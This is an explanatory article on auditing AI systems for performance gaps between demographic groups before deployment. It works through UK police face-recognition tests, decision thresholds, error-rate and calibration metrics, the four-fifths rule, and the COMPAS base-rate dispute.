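# Testing AI systems for performance differences between demographic groups before deployment

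## What a subgroup performance audit is

A subgroup performance audit is a structured test of whether an AI system's errors or decisions differ between defined groups of people, such as women and men, or older and younger patients. Companies, public bodies and outside researchers audit systems that detect pedestrians, support diagnosis, match faces, score loan applications or screen job candidates. An audit is pre-deployment if it happens before the system makes or informs decisions about real people in the intended setting.

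Police in the UK use face-recognition software made by Cognitec to search a national database of about 19 million custody photographs. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, and the software returns the stored photographs that resemble it most. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the software for the Home Office (the interior ministry) and found that it performed very well on average (*Facial Recognition Technologies*, 2025). At one setting, it returned the right photograph in 99.0% of searches for people who were in the database, and it returned a wrong person in 2.7% of searches for people who were not. This false-match rate was 0.04% for White faces and 5.5% for Black faces. The 5.5% combines very different rates for Black men (0.4%) and Black women (9.9%). A false match harms the person whose photograph is returned, usually someone of the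 same ethnicity and sex as the person in the submitted picture, because police may then treat them as a potential suspect.

### Scores, thresholds and labels

Face-matching software computes a score, here a number for how alike two faces are. A lending model's score might be the estimated chance that an applicant will default, and a medical model's the estimated chance of disease. A score settles nothing until someone chooses a decision threshold, the score above which the system acts. In the notation of Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, a model produces a score R and predicts "yes" whenever R ≥ τ, where τ is the threshold. Moving τ trades one kind of error for another, and the trade can differ by group. The National Physical Laboratory ran the Cognitec software at five thresholds:

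| Threshold | Right photograph returned | Wrong person returned, all searches | White faces | Black women's faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.90, the software makes no false matches, but it fails in about one in twelve of the searches that should have succeeded, and it fails more often for Black people (13%) than for Asian people (2%). Whether it treats groups alike therefore depends on the threshold, and the police have not published the one they use. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports a success rate of over 99% at the operational setting. On the laboratory's photographs, the software reached 99% only at thresholds below 0.85, where false matches also start to become more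 common for some groups.

A subgroup performance audit needs two kinds of label. A group label is the recorded or inferred group membership of a person in the test data. The laboratory's volunteers, for example, stated their own ethnicity and gender. An outcome label is the recorded answer that testers score the system's output against. In the face test, that answer was whether two photographs showed the same person, and the testers could be sure of it because each volunteer had sat for both. A hospital or bank has to take its outcome labels from records, such as diagnoses or missed repayments.

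The last basic term is the base rate, the share of a group that truly has the outcome. When few people in a group have a condition, a model can call nearly everyone healthy and still be right most of the time, so high accuracy can hide a failure to detect true cases. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a model whose predictions for men with a high body-mass index were right 89% of the time, even though it caught only 10% (±10 percentage points) of the true cases among them. The model also correctly cleared 95% of the men without the condition. Together, these three figures imply a base rate of roughly 7%.

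### The parts of an audit

In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) treat a subgroup performance test as a series of design choices, each of which can change the result. Eight of these choices are important enough to count as the parts of an audit: the system and its version, the intended use, the population, the groups, the outcome, the metric, the comparison, and the rule for acting on the results.

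The software version matters in an audit because performance can change between versions. The laboratory tested Cognitec's version 5.5 because the police were using it. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the vendor had by then reached version 5.9, and its marketing manager said the upgrades had greatly reduced bias. That may well be true, but the test of 5.5 can't confirm or refute it, and the upgrades don't help people whom version 5.5 wrongly matches.

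Testers also have to decide what counts as part of the system. As Barocas and colleagues point out, a face matcher depends on a separate detector to find the face first, so a test that uses only images in which the detector succeeded will miss the detector's failures. The laboratory handled this by counting any image the software could not process as a search that returned nobody. It did not include the officers who review the candidates, so its figures describe only the software.

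Intended use determines whom an error harms. In a search after the event, a false match harms somebody in the database. If an officer photographs a person in the street and searches on the spot, it harms the person photographed. The use also determines the population, meaning the people the system will be used on and the conditions in which it will be used. Test data can only approximate that population. The laboratory searched for 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) among about 180,000 custody photographs, spread evenly over six combinations of ethnicity and sex. The volunteers' pictures were mostly sharp and well posed. Police pictures often come from CCTV or dashcams, and the test can't show how the gaps would change on those.

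The laboratory's groups were three ethnicities, two genders and four age bands, plus intersectional groups, which combine two or more attributes (Black women, for example). There was no separate result for the 24 volunteers of mixed or other ethnicity. The outcome was a true match, and the metrics were the share of true matches found and the share of searches that wrongly returned someone. Most audits use two similar metrics, the miss rate (the share of true cases that the system fails to flag) and the false alarm rate (the share of non-cases that it wrongly flags).

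The audit then calculates the performance gap, which is the difference between two groups' figures. Here the gap between Black and White faces was about 5.5 percentage points at threshold 0.80. Because any sample will show some difference by chance, the audit also checks whether chance could explain the gap. The laboratory called a gap statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. The gaps between White faces and each of the other two groups easily met this standard, but the gap between Asian faces (4.0%) and Black faces (5.5%) did not.

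The last part of an audit is the rule for acting on the result, which is the part audits most often leave vague. The National Physical Laboratory set out its criteria most clearly in a second test, *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). It considers a system equitable if performance does not vary between groups, if the variation is not statistically significant, or if the variation makes no practical difference to the people affected. The second criterion is weak because it is easier to meet when a tester recruits fewer people. None of the three criteria covers what the police should do with a system that fails.

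Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported from internal documents that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced it. The share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about lost leads, and the order lasted a month. Some of the lost leads must have been false matches, but the figures don't show how many. There would have been less to negotiate afterwards if the chiefs had agreed before the test how large a gap they would accept and how many leads they would give up to stay within it. Some proposals in medicine do more to specify responses in advance. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) lists three possible responses for a high-priority group: collect more data,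 apply a statistical correction in the meantime, or restrict the model's use. The institution still chooses among them.

### Audits before release and other kinds of scrutiny

The police had upgraded to the Cognitec software in 2021 and were running around 25,000 searches a month by the time the test results came out, so that test was not a pre-deployment audit. The laboratory's test of the replacement software, from Idemia, was one, and it used the same volunteers and photographs. At any threshold between 3052 and 3981 on Idemia's own scale, the software made no errors for any group. Outside that range, gaps appeared. At 7727, a much stricter setting, it found 95.3% of the Black men but only 90.2% of the Black women. The audit therefore identified a range of safe settings, at least for photographs as good as these.

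Monitoring checks whether the audit's result holds in real use by measuring performance after release on the people and inputs the system encounters. The Home Office promises such monitoring in its *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test. Gaps can appear after an audit that found none, and *KAISEN* (2026), a study of auditing methods for clinical risk models, notes that they can widen as patient populations and coding practices shift. They also vary from place to place. The measure of subgroup vulnerability in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* ranged from 0.032 to 0.394 across 145 hospitals. Differences between sites and changes over time are good reasons to repeat the audit at each site and at intervals after release.

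Some failures come from how people use the software, and laboratory tests of the algorithm cannot find them. In November 2026 the police inspectorate for England and Wales reported on retrospective facial recognition searches. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays the Guardian's coverage, says the inspectors found that some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead and needed further enquiries. Some users had also uploaded blurred pictures or pictures with several faces.

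A subgroup performance audit differs from a review of documents. Barocas and colleagues avoid the word "audit" because in other industries it means an official examination, with agreed roles, that covers procedures and paperwork as well as outputs. Documents can show that a company ran a test and who approved the result, but measuring an error rate requires running the system on people whose group and true outcome are known.

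A subgroup performance audit does not determine whether a system should exist. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (2026) that an audit may end up certifying an unequal policy if it starts after an institution has chosen its objective. Their example is a US health algorithm that used patients' predicted costs as a proxy for medical need, although less money had been spent on Black patients than on others who were just as ill. A careful audit could catch that fault by comparing the model's predictions with how ill patients were. But an audit could not show whether police should be searching 19 million custody photographs, even if it found equal error rates across groups.

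Much of the published evidence nevertheless comes from systems already in use. Barocas and colleagues explain that outsiders carried out most of the well-known studies without the developers' help and could only test what was on the market, while developers rarely publish their own results. These studies are relevant to testing before release because they show where earlier tests missed problems, or in some cases found problems but little changed. For example, Wilding and Boffey report that the Home Office's own tests in 2022 had already found more false matches for women than for men.

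The evidence also comes from several fields. Transport and medicine are safety-critical in the engineering sense because a failure can injure or kill. A wrongly refused loan or job application does neither, but it can leave someone without a home or a livelihood. Auditors in lending and hiring work with the same groups, labels and thresholds as those in transport and medicine.

### From hiring tests to face recognition

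Comparing results by group is older than machine learning. In the United States, the practice developed around the tests employers used to select staff. In 1978, four federal agencies issued joint guidelines that had employers compare selection rates, the share of each group that was selected. The US drug regulator also requires separate clinical-trial results by race, gender and age. In face recognition, researchers had been comparing groups since the early 2000s, but the US standards institute NIST for years reported mainly average error rates for commercial products.

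*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) drew public attention to performance differences between demographic groups. Buolamwini and Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and ran them through three commercial products that label a face as female or male. Microsoft's product was right 93.7% of the time overall, but it mislabeled 20.8% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. IBM's product mislabeled 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru observed that a company might use the overall accuracy to justify releasing such a product. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) applied the same division by skin tone to detecting pedestrians in road scenes. NIST published its own breakdown of face-recognition errors by race, sex, age and country of birth the same year.

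This kind of testing is now fairly routine in some places. The National Physical Laboratory (2026) has since tested a live face-recognition system, Corsight's Apollo 4, on the same volunteers. Researchers have also begun to ask when the audits themselves go wrong. *KAISEN* treats an audit as a measuring instrument and points out that at least three situations produce the same clean output: there is no gap, the test looked at the wrong features, or the group was too small for the test to detect anything.

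Measurement error in an audit has three main sources. A group may contain too few people to give a stable estimate of performance. Group labels may be missing or wrong. The recorded outcomes or inputs may also misrepresent what they are meant to measure, as when an auditor uses hospital records of what a patient's care cost to judge how ill the patient was.

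## The error rates that audits compare

Suppose a hospital has a model that flags patients it predicts will need follow-up care after they go home. Auditors test it on the records of 2,000 past patients, 1,000 in group A and 1,000 in group B. In each group, 100 patients turned out to need the care (the true cases). The model flags 95 of the true cases in group A and 85 in group B. It also flags 45 patients in each group who did not need the care.

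Each patient is then a case the model found (a true positive, TP), a case it missed (a false negative, FN), a false alarm (a false positive, FP) or someone it correctly cleared (a true negative, TN). The common metrics are ratios calculated from the number of patients in each category.

| Metric | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / everyone | 950/1,000 = 95% | 940/1,000 = 94% |
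| Miss rate | FN / (TP + FN) | 5/100 = 5% | 15/100 = 15% |
| False alarm rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 45/900 = 5% | 45/900 = 5% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 95/140 = 68% | 85/130 = 65% |
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / everyone | 140/1,000 = 14% | 130/1,000 = 13% |

Accuracy differs by one percentage point between the groups, but patients who need care are three times as likely to go without it in group B. The accuracy gap is small because accuracy is calculated over all patients, and the ten extra misses in group B are 1% of its 1,000 patients but 10% of the 100 who need care.

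The miss rate and precision also have different denominators, since the miss rate is a share of the people who needed care and precision is a share of the people the model flagged. Precision therefore matters to a nurse working through the list of flagged patients. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) lists a related metric, the false omission rate, which is the share of people the model clears who turn out to be cases. Here it is 5/860 (0.6%) for group A and 15/870 (1.7%) for group B. Both figures look reassuring, but they are based on the same missed patients as the miss rates of 5% and 15%.

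Many papers report the detection rate, TP / (TP + FN), instead of the miss rate. It is also called the true positive rate, sensitivity or recall, and it equals 100% minus the miss rate. The word "positive" causes more confusion because it can refer to either outcome. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) examines a system that predicts which students are at risk of failing, and uses "positive" to mean predicted success. A false positive there is a struggling student whom the system expects to do well, and whom advisers may never hear about. A reader who assumed the medical convention would confuse false positives with false negatives.

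### Summarising a gap

An audit can reduce two miss rates to one number in several ways. Subtracting them gives 10 percentage points, and dividing them gives a ratio of 3. Dividing the detection rates instead gives 0.85/0.95, or 0.89, which would pass a test that requires only a ratio of at least four-fifths. All of these numbers describe the same 20 missed patients, but a vendor would presumably prefer to publish the 0.89 because it makes the gap look smaller.

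*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that the choice between reporting a difference and reporting a ratio can affect how unfair a system appears. Ratios of rare errors are especially easy to misread. For example, miss rates of 0.1% and 0.3% have a ratio of 3, but the difference is only two missed patients per thousand who have the condition. The simplest protection is to publish both groups' rates beside any summary of the gap.

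Another approach is to report only how the system performs for the group it serves worst. Pfohl and colleagues describe research that defines fairness this way and aims to make the worst group's performance as good as possible. In the hospital example, the worst-group miss rate is 15%. Nobody can improve this measure by harming the other group. If the model started missing 15 cases in group A as well, the difference would fall to zero and the ratio to 1, but the worst-group figure would stay at 15%. It would also stay at 15% if the model became perfect for group A, so it can't replace a measure of the gap.

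The equalized odds difference covers both kinds of error. It is the larger of the gap in detection rates and the gap in false alarm rates:

EOD = max( |TPR_A − TPR_B| , |FPR_A − FPR_B| )

TPR is the detection rate and FPR the false alarm rate. The hospital's model has an EOD of max(0.10, 0), or 0.10. You can't tell from the EOD which error produced it or which group is worse off. In the documentation for Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit for measuring such gaps, *Common fairness metrics* calculates the EOD for 18 made-up people in three groups and gets 1.0, the largest possible value. The detection rates in that data differ by at most 0.2. The 1.0 comes from false alarms, because the model flagged both non-cases in one group but not the only non-case in another.

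### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favourable decision. In the hospital example, the favourable decision is the flag, because it brings extra care. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, so group B's is 0.13/0.14, or 0.93. If a flag led to a fraud investigation instead, the favourable decision would be no flag. The selection rates would then be 86% for group A and 87% for group B, giving group A an impact ratio of 0.99.

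The four-fifths rule, from the 1978 US guidelines on hiring tests, sets a threshold at an impact ratio of 0.8. Under the federal regulations of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), agencies will generally regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact and a higher ratio as no such evidence. However, a smaller difference can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. The rule has always been a rule of thumb for US employment, and *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'* (Maurer, 2026) reports that the EEOC has proposed rescinding the guidelines that contain it. Developers have nonetheless applied the 0.8 threshold to a wide range of other systems, a practice that Fairlearn calls wrong in many scenarios.

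The result also depends heavily on how selective the process is. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2026) compares two employers. The first hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75, and fails the four-fifths rule. The second hires 90% and 73%, a ratio of 0.81, and passes. Yet for every 1,000 Black applicants, the gap is 5 jobs at the first employer and 170 at the second.

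A more basic limitation is that selection rates don't measure whether decisions were correct, because they are calculated only from the system's decisions and people's group labels. Raghavan and Kim point out that a model making random predictions would pass. If the hospital drew 140 patients by lot from each group, the impact ratio would be a perfect 1.0, but the hospital would find only about 14 of the 100 true cases in each group. Fairlearn quotes a less obvious example from a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in which a company hires the same share of two groups but chooses carefully in one and carelessly in the other. The carelessly chosen employees then perform worse on average, which gives their group a bad track record.

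Selection rates can be compared without outcome labels, which is sometimes an advantage. Once a hiring system is in use, the employer never learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed, so it can't calculate a miss rate for the whole pool, but it can still compare selection rates. Outcome labels can also reflect past discrimination. A model trained on the decisions of managers who unfairly turned down women can reproduce those decisions and score well on every error rate, while a comparison of selection rates would expose the pattern. But before release, a developer usually has a dataset with recorded outcomes, which is why Raghavan and Kim want audits at that stage to measure accuracy and calibration by group as well as selection.

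### How the threshold changes the gap

So far the hospital's model has had a single set of results. In fact it gives each patient a score between 0 and 1, the estimated chance that the patient will need care, and the hospital flags everyone who scores 0.20 or more. The same scores would have produced other results at other thresholds:

| Threshold | Miss rate, A | Miss rate, B | False alarm rate, each group | Difference in miss rates | Ratio of miss rates | Impact ratio |
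|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2% | 8% | 7% | 6 points | 4.0 | 0.96 |
| 0.20 | 5% | 15% | 5% | 10 points | 3.0 | 0.93 |
| 0.50 | 20% | 45% | 1% | 25 points | 2.25 | 0.72 |

Applying the same threshold to everyone excludes more true cases in group B because they tend to score lower. Eighty of the 100 cases in group A score at least 0.50, compared with 55 in group B. Group B's scores could be lower if, for example, its patients had seen doctors less often and their records contained fewer warning signs.

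Raising the threshold from 0.10 to 0.50 more than quadruples the difference in miss rates but lowers their ratio from 4 to 2.25, so someone who tracked only the ratio would conclude that the gap was narrowing. The same model's impact ratio passes the four-fifths test at 0.10 and 0.20 but fails at 0.50. Auditors therefore need to test the threshold the hospital will use, and preferably those on either side of it, since institutions often adjust thresholds later.

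Because the results depend on the threshold, a threshold can also be chosen just to pass the test. Raghavan and Kim note that an employer could pick one that equalises selection rates even though the underlying ranking strongly favours one group. If recruiters then work down the ranked list, the disadvantage returns at that stage, and a test applied at the threshold can't detect it.

The hospital could instead set a separate threshold for each group. If it kept 0.20 for group A and used 0.10 for group B, the miss rates would be 5% for group A and 8% for group B, and the false alarm rates would be 5% and 7%. The equalized odds difference would fall from 0.10 to 0.03. In group B, the hospital would find seven more cases but would also raise 18 more false alarms.

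*KAISEN*, the study of auditing methods for clinical risk models, tested separate decision thresholds for patients with different types of insurance, using simulated data covering 16 diseases. It chose thresholds that kept overall accuracy at 96% or more of its original level. The average equalized odds difference fell from 0.509 to 0.224, with a reduction in all 48 runs. These simulations show that the method can reduce the measured difference, but not how large the benefit would be in a real hospital. The hospital would also need to know each patient's group when making a decision and justify treating patients with the same score differently.

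### Calibration and ranking accuracy

Two further metrics evaluate the scores themselves, before anyone applies a threshold. A model is calibrated for a group if its scores match how often the outcome occurs in that group. Formally, for every score r and group g,

P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = g) = r

where Y = 1 means that the person is a true case, R is the score and G is the group. Among people in group g with a score of 30%, about 30% should turn out to be cases.

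The hospital's model fails this test for group B. It gives scores between 0.20 and 0.50 to 51 patients from group A, of whom 15 (29%) are true cases, and to 66 patients from group B, of whom 30 (45%) are true cases. If the average score in this band is 0.30 for both groups, the model is about right for group A and understates the risk in group B by about 15 percentage points.

A common summary is the expected calibration error. The auditor sorts a group's members into bins by score, finds the distance between the average score and the actual share of cases in each bin, and averages those distances, weighting each bin by the number of people in it:

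ECE_g = Σ (people in bin / people in group) × |share of cases in bin − average score in bin|

The weighting can hide a serious error. The 15-point error in group B affects 66 of its 1,000 patients, so it adds only about 0.01 to the group's total. *KAISEN* therefore also reports the maximum calibration error, which is the distance in the worst bin. In its simulated data, the maximum error averaged 0.341, about five times the average expected calibration error. The two measures also produced different rankings of patient characteristics by how poorly calibrated the scores were.

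Ranking accuracy is the chance that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case. Its usual name is AUC, for "area under the curve", because it equals the area under a plot of the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. For a group g,

AUC_g = P(a case in g outscores a non-case in g) + ½ P(they tie)

An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The hospital's model scores high for both groups, with an AUC of about 0.98 for group A and 0.94 for group B if patients in the same score band are counted as tied.

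AUC is useful before anyone has chosen a threshold, but it compares people only with others in their own group. If the model halved every score in group B, the group's ranking and AUC would not change, but at a threshold of 0.20 the model would miss every case in the group that had originally scored below 0.40. In *KAISEN*'s simulations, gaps in AUC were also smaller than gaps in error rates. Equal AUCs are therefore weak evidence that a system with a fixed threshold treats groups alike.

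### Matching the metric to the harm

A system is unlikely to equalise all of these metrics at once, partly because base rates often differ between groups, so an audit needs to prioritise some of them. Auditors usually choose by working out whom each kind of error harms, and how badly.

For a car's pedestrian detector, the miss rate is the most important error rate to compare, because the car may hit a person it fails to detect. A false alarm can cause needless and dangerous braking, but no pedestrian is involved, so the error can't be assigned to a group. In a police face search, the worst error is a false match, which harms the person wrongly identified, so the audit should compare how often people from each group are falsely matched.

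*Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) draws the same contrast between medicine and criminal justice. If a disease detector finds 90% of cases in one group and 60% in another, sick people have a 10% chance of a missed diagnosis in the first group and a 40% chance in the second. For a tool that predicts reoffending, the paper prioritizes false alarms, because a court may treat someone more harshly for a crime that person would never have committed. If the false alarm rates were 10% in one group and 30% in another, people who would not reoffend would be wrongly flagged three times as often in the second group.

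Which error rate to compare is more debatable for loans. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) weights false negatives by α and false positives by β, and minimises the weighted total while holding false negative rates equal between groups. It argues that refusing credit to people who deserve it does more social harm than lending to people who may be unable to repay. On that view, an audit should compare the share of creditworthy applicants whom the lender refuses in each group. But a borrower who defaults can end up with debts and a damaged credit record, so lending to people who can't repay can harm them as well as the bank. A lender that approved nearly everyone in one group would refuse very few of its creditworthy applicants, but could still leave many people in that group worse off.

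*Fairness vs Performance* identifies an assumption behind this difficulty. The standard error-rate metrics treat a positive decision as equally good or bad for people who have the outcome and people who don't. The paper's alternative assigns a value to every combination of decision and outcome. In the hospital example, an auditor might add 10 points for each case found and subtract 1 for each false alarm. The benefit would then be (95 × 10) − 45 = 905 points for group A and 805 for group B. These totals depend on the chosen values, which somebody has to defend, but stating the values lets others dispute them. Comparing only miss rates implicitly gives false alarms a weight of zero.

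*KAISEN* offers a systematic way to choose which metric to prioritize, based on who reads the score, when they receive it, what action it triggers, and what harm missed cases and false alarms cause. It applies this method to three kinds of hospital prediction.

| Prediction | Who uses the score | What a high score triggers | Priority metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days | Discharge planners and case managers | Early follow-up, home nursing, remote monitoring | Miss rate |
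| Sepsis | Nurses, rapid-response teams, physicians | Blood tests, antibiotics, fluids | Miss rate at a fixed alarm rate |
| Death in hospital | Intensive-care teams | Closer monitoring, transfer, talks with the family about the goals of care | Calibration |

For readmission, a missed case means a high-risk patient goes home without support, while a false alarm mostly wastes staff time. Missing a case is even more serious with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *KAISEN* cites research on septic shock in which each hour of delay before effective antibiotics was associated with an average drop in survival of about 7.6%. But sepsis alarms go off at the bedside all day, and staff who hear too many false ones start to ignore them. A developer could lower the miss rate for every group by sounding the alarm constantly, so comparing miss rates makes sense only if the alarm rate is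 held fixed.

When a model predicts a patient's risk of death, doctors use the number itself. If the model puts the risk at 60% when it is really 40%, they may bring up limiting treatment earlier than they should. A model could make that mistake throughout one group and still rank that group's patients perfectly by risk. The priority is therefore calibration within each group, including the error in the worst-calibrated risk bin.

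This argument is based on how hospitals work rather than on an experiment, and most of it is convincing. Its weakest step is treating false alarms in readmission as mainly a waste of resources. *Fairness Theatre* points out that when support is limited, a wrongly flagged student takes an advising slot that could have gone to one who needed it. The same applies to patients. The hospital's model flags 270 people across the two groups, of whom 180 are true cases. If there are only 200 follow-up places and staff fill them at random from the list, about 67 go to patients who don't need them, and about 47 of the 180 true cases go without care. That is more than twice the 20 cases that the model missed. Where places are scarce, auditors should compare the share of true cases in each group who receive care, which depends on false alarms as well as misses.

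## Why groups can differ under an accurate model

When an auditor finds that a model misses 5% of the true cases in one group and 15% in another, the obvious conclusion is that the model works worse for the second group and is unfair to it. That conclusion rests on four claims:

1. The groups' error rates really do differ.
2. A model that was as accurate as possible for both groups would have equal error rates.
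3. The model is therefore less accurate for one group than it could be.
4. A model with that defect is unfair to the group.

If the samples are small or the labels are wrong, a measured gap in error rates between groups may not be real. Even a real gap doesn't show that the model has a defect, because accurate models often have unequal error rates.

A dispute over COMPAS, software that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend, made this widely known. Both sides had correct figures. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with later arrest records. Among defendants with no later arrest, the software had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, since about the same share of Black and white defendants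 with that rating went on to reoffend.

### How unequal base rates force a gap

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how this was possible. Take a group of n people with base rate p. It contains pn true cases, and a model with miss rate FNR finds pn(1 − FNR) of them. If its precision is PPV, the model also raises (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms for each case it finds. Dividing the false alarms by the (1 − p)n non-cases gives the false alarm rate:

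FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a model has 80% precision and a 20% miss rate in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but the base rate is 20% in one group and 50% in the other.

| | Base rate 20% | Base rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 200 | 500 |
| Cases found | 160 | 400 |
| False alarms | 40 | 100 |
| Non-cases | 800 | 500 |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 20% |

The false alarm rate is 20% in the second group and 5% in the first, although the model finds the same share of cases in both and its flags are equally reliable. To lower the second group's rate to 5% at the same precision, the model would have to miss 80% of that group's cases. Raising the first group's rate to 20% would also make the rates equal, but precision in that group would fall to 50%, so a flag would be less reliable there than in the second group.

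In the Broward County data, the reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With equal precision and equal miss rates, this difference alone would make the false alarm rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. Chouldechova calculated that equalising false alarm rates at equal precision would raise the miss rate for Black defendants to around 70%. The equation holds for bad models as well as good ones, so it can show that some combinations of rates are impossible, but not that COMPAS was a good model or that its developer could not have done better.

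Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. They considered three conditions: the scores are calibrated within each group, true cases have the same average score in both groups, and non-cases have the same average score in both groups. Calibration means that a group's average score equals its base rate. If x is the average score of non-cases and y that of cases, then

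(1 − p)x + py = p

Base rates of 20% and 50% give two equations, 0.8x + 0.2y = 0.2 and 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5. The only solution to both is x = 0 and y = 1, so every non-case scores 0 and every case scores 1. Perfect prediction is therefore one exception to the theorem. The other is equal base rates, which make the two equations the same. A model can then meet all three conditions, at least by giving everyone the base rate as a score, though that score would not help distinguish cases from non-cases.

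Under the theorem's approximate version, a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. Base rates are often far from equal. In criminal justice, according to *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), they differ far more between men and women than between any racial groups. But a small difference in base rates makes only a small gap unavoidable, so a vendor who attributes a large gap to slightly different base rates should have to show the calculation.

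A group can also have a higher rate of one kind of error and a lower rate of the other. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) constructs perfectly calibrated scores for two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. At a threshold of 0.50, the first group has more false alarms (26.7% against 9.3%) and the second has more misses (52.6% against 28.2%). Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 brings both of its error rates to about 27%, close to the first group's. However, a person with a 40% risk is then flagged in the second group but cleared in the first.

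### Gaps at equal base rates

Groups can differ under an accurate model even when their base rates are equal. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines people who are each given a random coin, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. No method could predict better, and the algorithm does not use the room in its predictions.

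Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads at the labelled rates, ten people in each room get heads. An algorithm that predicts heads when the label is above 0.5 misses one of the ten in room A and four of the ten in room B, and its false alarm rates are 30% and 40%. The error rates are higher in room B because more people there have coins with labels close to 0.5, which are harder to predict.

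Hedden concedes that real groups with equal base rates probably have more similar spreads of risk than these rooms do. The cases also differ because a hospital can often get better records, while nobody can get a more informative label for a coin. If one group's outcomes are hard to predict because doctors have ordered fewer tests for its patients, the model may be the best possible with the data it has, but the hospital could still fix a cause of the gap.

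Economists call the general problem infra-marginality. A decision-maker who applies the same standard to everyone treats borderline people alike, but an error rate averages over everyone, including people far from the borderline. Precision can mislead for the same reason. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) describes a bank that lends to anyone at least 90% likely to repay. If the white applicants above that line are all 95% likely to repay and the Black applicants above it are all 99% likely, the bank's records will make it look as if it held Black applicants to a higher standard, although it used the same one for both groups.

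Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, worked through what equal false alarm rates would require in Broward County. They suppose that society would accept detaining four people to prevent one violent crime, so a court should detain anyone with a risk of at least 25%. Their model ranked Black and white defendants about equally well, with an AUC of 0.76 and 0.75, but the false alarm rate was much higher for Black defendants, 21% of whom the police rearrested for violence, compared with 12% of white defendants. The least costly way to equalise the rates was to detain white defendants from a risk of 17% and Black defendants only from 31%. (One sentence in the paper attaches these figures to the opposite groups, but its argument works only this way round.)

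A developer could also equalise false alarm rates by making the model worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel grouped high-risk and low-risk Black defendants and gave them their average score, as if the model had ignored what distinguished them. The false alarm rates became equal once the AUC for Black defendants had dropped to 0.57, barely better than chance. An auditor who checked only false alarm rates would have recorded an improvement.

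### What the best possible model would do

Base rates and borderline cases are two reasons an accurate model can have unequal errors. Pfohl and colleagues ask more generally what the best possible predictor would do, given how the groups came to differ. They define this predictor as a model whose score equals the true risk among people with the same recorded information, which may or may not include their group.

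The analysis uses causal graphs, which are diagrams of what influences what. In some problems, the recorded features (X) help cause the outcome (Y), as smoking helps cause heart disease. In others, the outcome causes the features, as an infection causes a fever. In each type of problem, groups can differ in two basic ways.

| Setting | What differs between groups | Guaranteed without group membership | Guaranteed with group membership |
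|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The features; people with the same features have the same risk | Same score means same risk | Same score means same risk |
| Outcome shift | The risk of people with the same features | Neither property | Same score means same risk |
| Label shift | The base rate; cases look alike in both groups, and so do non-cases | Equal error rates | Same score means same risk |
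| Presentation shift | How cases or non-cases look; the base rate is the same | Neither property | Same score means same risk |

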